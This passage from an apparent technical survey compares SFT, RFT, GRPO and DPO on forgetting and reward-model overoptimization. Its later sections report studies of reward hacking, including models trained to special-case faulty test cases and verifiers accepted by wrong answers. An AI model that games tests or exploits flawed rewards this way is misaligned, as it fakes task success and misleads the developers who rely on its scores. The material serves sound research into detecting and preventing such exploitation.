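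SimPO, one of the offline methods, uses a pairwise loss like DPO's but without a reference model. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than the offline methods. Negative gradients made little difference. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 is filtered SFT on fresh samples, so a supervised loss protected earlier abilities as well as GRPO did.

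The comparison covers one task and one model. It also doesn't establish what made the offline data harmful. Other models wrote those answers, so they differed from the policy's own output from the start, whereas answers the policy wrote before training would only become outdated as it trained.

### The loss itself is not the cause

Two further tests kept the SFT loss and changed only the labels. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct labelling of the digits that is closest in KL divergence to the pretrained network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the second, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network in accuracy and forgetting. The target distribution therefore mattered more than the loss, at least on this small task.

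They also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient ends at the policy closest to its starting point among those that always pass. The proof treats training as a series of nearly exact fits to the policy's own correct answers. Small gradient steps behave somewhat differently. In the three-answer example, with one logit per answer, they make B about 30 times as likely as C by the time the policy passes 99% of the time, whereas the closest policy with that pass rate would keep the original ratio of four to one. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.76 instead of the minimum of 0.64. A policy that passed equally often but whose correct answers were all C would have a divergence of 2.23, so the policy gradient still ends relatively close.

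The ideal labels follow the distribution that one round of RFT targets when the model filters its own samples. A model trained with RFT should therefore forget very little, but language models trained this way can forget a lot.

### Refreshing the samples

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) compared three methods: one-round RFT (called Self-SFT in the paper), SFT on correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and GRPO. The new tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown. The study measured forgetting on the tasks each run had not trained on, and on mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with KL(π₀‖π) on the new task in brackets.

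| Model and new task | SFT on the larger model's answers | SFT on the initial model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.2 (61.1) | 6.9 (52.4) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 (48.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 (1,254.7) | 25.3 (796.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 (47.8) | 3.0 (25.0) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 (9.2) | 14.0 (3.0) | 0.5 (0.4) |
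| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 (846.6) | 19.5 (896.1) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Training on the initial model's own answers moved the policy 7 to 26 times as far in KL as GRPO did, so it did not produce the ideal distribution it targeted. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, which pulls the model towards those particular texts instead of the whole distribution they were sampled from.

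Iterative-SFT samples new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and forgot at most slightly more than GRPO, so it didn't need a new batch for every update. Iterative-SFT uses the same loss and filter as Self-SFT, and both train on the model's own answers, but Iterative-SFT's answers are more recent. This makes it the best test of the effect of fresher data, although it also ran for more epochs.

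GRPO forgot little even when it learned more than SFT. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT on the larger model's answers gained 25.5 and lost 36.4. REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate, also lost nothing, but this is weaker evidence because it gained only 7.5 points. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

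SFT on answers collected during a GRPO run produced close to the same gain and the same forgetting as GRPO itself. This extends the digit experiment on RL outputs to language models.

### Why reverse KL might forget less

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why SFT forgets more than RL. The usual labels, mass-covering for SFT's forward KL and mode-seeking for RL's reverse KL, imply the opposite. In the simulation, bell curves on a line represent abilities. The target has an old peak at −3, which holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5.

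When the policy was a single bell curve over the old peak, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old peak than reverse KL, as the labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" suggest. By the time the policy's overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The policy was then given a second peak at 0.5, because a pretrained model already has many abilities. In this setting, overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL.

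Forward KL trains on samples from the new peak, which the policy's second peak barely reaches at first. To cover those samples, training stretches the second peak and then moves probability away from the old one. Reverse KL trains on the policy's own samples and shifts the second peak across, leaving the old one mostly in place. It protects the old peak only if the model starts with some ability close to the new skill. When the second peak started further from its target, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

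The simulation is more an illustration than a test. The forward-KL run that forgot used 15 times the learning rate of the reverse-KL run, and forward KL failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate. The simulation also puts old and new abilities in one distribution, whereas a language model usually shows them in answers to different prompts.

### How far the KL rule extends

Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and KL(π₀‖π). In the table above, GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, but the SFT variant with the larger KL forgets more in only two of the six rows. KL values are even harder to compare across tasks. Qwen lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 with MMLU as the task, but 6.2 points at a KL of 47.8 with IFEval.

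*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between the old and new policies on an earlier task limits how much reward can be lost on that task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before. Limiting KL on the new task protects an earlier task only if the prompts and answers of the two tasks are similar enough.

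### An explanation from the size of the updates

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end of training, accuracy on a task had fallen from its earlier best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

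They attribute this to implicit regularization. In their theorem, an RL update's expected interference with earlier tasks is roughly that of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1−p), which is at most 1/4. Shenfeld and colleagues summarize the explanation as crediting negative examples. The baseline connects the two descriptions, because it gives wrong answers their negative weight and also supplies the factor 1−p.

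The theorem does not fit GRPO well, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor. Training with RLOO, a similar algorithm without that division, caused about as much forgetting, at 2.1 points. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 has no baseline, so its factor would be p, which is ten times as large as the variance factor at a pass rate of 90%. Yet REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison and in most of Chen and colleagues' tests.

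The experiments by Lai and colleagues also do not isolate the effect of negative examples, because SFT and GRPO differ in the source of the answers too. The methods also did not learn equally well. SFT reached 62.2% on questions about pathology images, while GRPO reached 41.3%. The four-way comparison is better evidence on negative examples because it varies them separately from sampling and compares forgetting at equal accuracy. Its results favour on-policy sampling as the explanation.

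RL did not always preserve general abilities. With ReMax, another policy-gradient algorithm, the model lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro under one of two prompt formats. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty kept its accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and needed several restarts.

### Later support and an exception

Several 2026 papers attribute the loss of earlier abilities to unfamiliar training text. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts a different token. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. If a policy gives a token a probability of 1%, that token appears in about one in a hundred of the policy's own samples at that point, but SFT trains on it every time the demonstration comes up.

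*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned a series of tasks by RL, and much worse results when SFT replaced RL. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested SFT on successful answers from a "self-teacher", which is the same model given feedback on its attempts. This led to more forgetting and less learning than on-policy training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses fresh samples within SFT. Before each new task, the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks, and its highest-scoring answers are added to the new training data. Because the model already assigns these answers high probability, training on them keeps it close to its previous state.

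The main exception comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026). They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probability for every possible next token. Either model can write the text on which the two are compared, so the researchers could change which one wrote it while keeping the same teacher. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

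At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the student's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5×10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the training text. At equal learning rates, students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison when the teacher wrote the text. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided the extra forgetting and gave about the same accuracy on the new tasks.

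This result limits the case for on-policy sampling but does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of it. They argue that fresh samples help because RL has many possible solutions and can settle on a nearby one. A student trained to match a fixed teacher has only one target distribution, so sampling cannot lead it to a nearer solution. The students in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

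The finding suggests that learning rates could explain some of the earlier gaps between SFT and RL. They probably do not explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, which tried overlapping rates for the two methods, from 10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ for RL. Chen and colleagues cut Self-SFT's rate tenfold and saw less forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for SFT (10⁻⁵) than for RL (10⁻⁶), which may account for much of the difference they found.

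## Whether a supervised loss prevents exploitation of a flawed reward

A policy that moves far from its starting point may exploit errors in the reward, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse. RL seems especially prone to this reward hacking because the model keeps generating new answers and training favours whichever ones score well. A supervised loss might seem safer because it only fits answers that already exist. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists fully offline training among the remedies for reward hacking because it avoids amplifying exploits online.

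But someone has to choose the answers that a supervised loss fits, and using a flawed reward to choose them is itself a search for high scores.

### How selection finds errors

Suppose a reward model gives 99% of a model's answers to a prompt scores equal to their quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless but get a score of 1, just above all the rest.

Best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best of n ordinary answers, and the quality of that best answer averages n/(n+1). The average true quality is therefore 0.99ⁿ·n/(n+1).

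| n | Worthless answers among the winners | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at 0.82 when n is 9 or 10, but the score keeps rising as n increases. A developer who ran SFT on best-of-64 winners would use an ordinary likelihood loss on a dataset with nearly perfect scores, yet almost half of the answers in that dataset would be worthless.

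When n is large, bad answers do harm only if the reward model ranks them at the very top. If it placed the same 1% between the 89th and 90th percentiles, their share of the winners would peak at just under 4% and fall to 0.06% at n = 64.

Training on answers that pass a flawed pass/fail filter also increases exploitation, but only to a limit. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and another 10% are wrong but pass. The filtered data are then 75% right and 25% wrong. SFT that fits these data exactly raises the rate of wrongly accepted answers from 10% to 25%, and further rounds don't change it because all the model's answers already pass. The problem is worse on hard prompts. If 1% of the answers are right and 3% are wrong but pass, three quarters of the filtered answers are exploits.

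### True reward against KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for best-of-n and PPO. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

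With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

RL: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d),

where R is the gain in gold score. Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

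Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

At a given KL divergence, best-of-n improved the answers more than RL did, but also exploited the proxy more. RL can increase KL through changes that have no effect on the reward, so this comparison does not show that selection is more dangerous. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal proxy scores, where they looked much more alike. RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak in gold score. Selection without any policy gradient thus gave no general protection against exploitation of the proxy.

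Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score that optimization could reach. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the formula. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, increasing it does not improve performance further, and doubling the useful KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. The formula fitted well for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. For both methods, the limit therefore comes from what the reward model could learn.

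### The same decline under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. For each model size and loss, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset.

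Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose KL constraints, most models did best after a quarter of the data, then declined. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain it. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, which supports the case for its fixed margin.

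Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, the form that described best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The fits therefore show that DPO declines in a similar way to RL and best-of-n, but not which of the two it resembles more.

Over-optimization probably has a different cause in offline DPO than in RL. A policy gradient leads the policy to new answers that the reward model scores incorrectly, whereas offline DPO never scores new answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which does not determine the probability of answers that no annotator saw.

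One way a model can exploit a flawed reward is by writing longer answers. In a simple regression, length explained more of the implicit reward for smaller models and for models under tight KL constraints, so these models seem to rely more on simple features of the data. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

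The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting the decline in win rate. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in classifying pairs had a clear relation to the win rate. Even a falling likelihood of the preferred answers was not a reliable sign, since win rates at first improved as it fell. To notice the decline, a developer would have to judge new samples from the model, which offline DPO does not otherwise need.

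### A stronger penalty

If the KL penalty is too weak, a natural remedy is a penalty that grows faster. Huang and colleagues propose one in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), keeps DPO's loss on pairs but changes the implicit reward. With z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it becomes

DPO: β·log z

χPO: β·(z + log z).

The added z corresponds to a penalty on the χ² divergence, which weights large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. Making an answer 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy raises DPO's implicit reward by 4.6β and χPO's by 103.6β. It therefore takes much stronger evidence to move a policy that far with χPO.

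Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 1%, and a flawed reward scores it five points above all the others, which tie. At β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum gives this answer 60% of the time, and the optimum under χPO's penalty gives it 4.4% of the time. Raising β to 3.3 would bring the KL optimum down to 4.4% too, but would weaken the preference between common answers. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores a point higher, the better one gets 62% under χPO's penalty at β = 1, compared with 58% under KL at β = 3.3.

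Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and a network that can represent the solution, χPO falls short of a comparison policy by at most a multiple of ε·√C, where ε measures the statistical error in the fitted reward and C measures how well the reference model covers the comparison policy's answers. This is a large theoretical improvement over DPO, whose guarantee in Song and colleagues' analysis needed coverage of every possible policy.

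The guarantee covers errors caused by too few comparisons. If annotators consistently prefer long letters to good ones, more data will only reinforce the error. The penalty is also the same whether or not a rare answer deserves its high score, so an excellent answer in the example would also stay at 4.4%.

Later work suggests that adapting the ordinary KL penalty during training can also improve on DPO with a fixed β, without adding a χ² penalty. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) again finds that performance rises and then falls for DPO and its variants, and proposes ε-DPO, which adapts the penalty in this way. ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO and achieved a better trade-off between performance and KL divergence than TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model.

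### Exploits learned from clean data

All these failures start from a flawed reward or incomplete comparisons, but SFT can also teach exploits directly if its training answers contain them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploits and testing them on 13 types that were not in the training data. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

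Removing every exploit from the training data would seem to solve this problem. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that it may not. Their procedure, which they call re-contextualization, has three steps:

1. Generate answers with a system prompt that encourages the model to exploit the tests.
2. Remove every answer that contains an exploit.
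3. Fine-tune on the remaining answers with that system prompt deleted.

The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The system prompt told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of its answers then did so. The researchers used best-of-10 sampling to select honest programs, with a language model as the judge. They also checked many answers by hand and removed two or three exploits the judge had missed. The final dataset had only 146 examples.

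After SFT on these honest programs, GPT-4o-mini exploited new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before. SFT on its honest answers with the system prompt kept in training made exploits less common. The increase therefore came from the mismatch between the prompt that produced the programs and the prompt used in training, not from the programs themselves.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before each program. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct function. SFT raises the likelihood of the whole text, so the model learned to think about exploits even when nothing in the prompt suggested them, and on new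 problems it sometimes carried them out.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text doesn't express that trait, may also explain the result. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Exploits became more common in GPT-4o and less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often used them before training. But in every model, deleting the system prompt led to more exploits than leaving it in. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini.

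The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the explanation directly, and Azarbal and colleagues agree that this would be valuable. They also say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models exploit rewards today.

Still, the result shows that a filter checking only the final program leaves the sampling policy's other tendencies in the data. Filtered SFT targets that policy conditioned on passing, and here the policy was a model instructed to cheat. Rationalization in STaR, which also deletes a hint before training, has the same structure.

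### One round and many rounds

Fixed data limit how far SFT, RWR and RFT can search, but DPO lacks this protection. For the first three methods, the loss does not directly raise the probability of an exploit that appears in no training answer.

Resampling from the updated model removes the limit. Suppose an exploit turns up once in a million answers and the reward model ranks it above everything else. In a single round of best-of-40, the exploit makes up 0.004% of the winners. With the same loss and the same 40 samples per prompt, a developer could instead run 20 rounds of best-of-2, fitting the model exactly to the winners after each round. The result is equivalent to a single round of best-of-1,048,576, and the exploit makes up 65% of the answers. A real run might never sample something so rare in the early rounds, but once the exploit is in the data, each round nearly doubles its share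 until it is common.

Gao and colleagues report a similar contrast. When samples are drawn from a fixed model, each extra unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many draws. In PPO, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Repeated updates against a faulty verifier can quickly make a model worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained an SFT checkpoint with GRPO against such a verifier, sampling only 320 answers in 20 rounds. The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. At the start, 56% of accepted answers were wrong. If that proportion had been the same on every prompt, an exact filter would have left 44% of answers correct. One round of RFT should therefore have been much safer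 than GRPO on this task, but the experiment did not include it.

RL can exploit a flawed reward less than a filter does. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right product and a chosen wrong answer. Before RL, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, and an exact filter would have preserved that share. Policy-gradient training cut it to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. GRPO raised it by 66 percentage points when the same wrong answer passed on every problem.

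Because the problems share one network, rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too. This effect is weak for a wrong answer that passes on almost every problem. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the difference disappeared. A KL penalty also pulled the policy back towards the filter, which was a drawback where RL had been removing exploits. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

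These results should extend to filtered SFT that draws new samples for every update, because its average step is the same as the policy gradient's. Only RFT that closely fits one fixed batch should behave like the filter. Li and colleagues did not train either version, and their network had about 100,000 parameters, so both predictions need testing on language models.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained RFT and a policy gradient against the same exploitable reward. Chaudhry's comparison of RFT and GRPO comes closest, but its verifier had no deliberate flaw. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used exploitable rewards but compared only policy-gradient algorithms. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with GRPO exploited the reward far less than those trained with DAPO or RLOO, but the ranking changed with model size. A fair test of RFT would therefore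 need several policy-gradient algorithms and model sizes. It would also need separate versions of RFT that resample once, occasionally and at every update.
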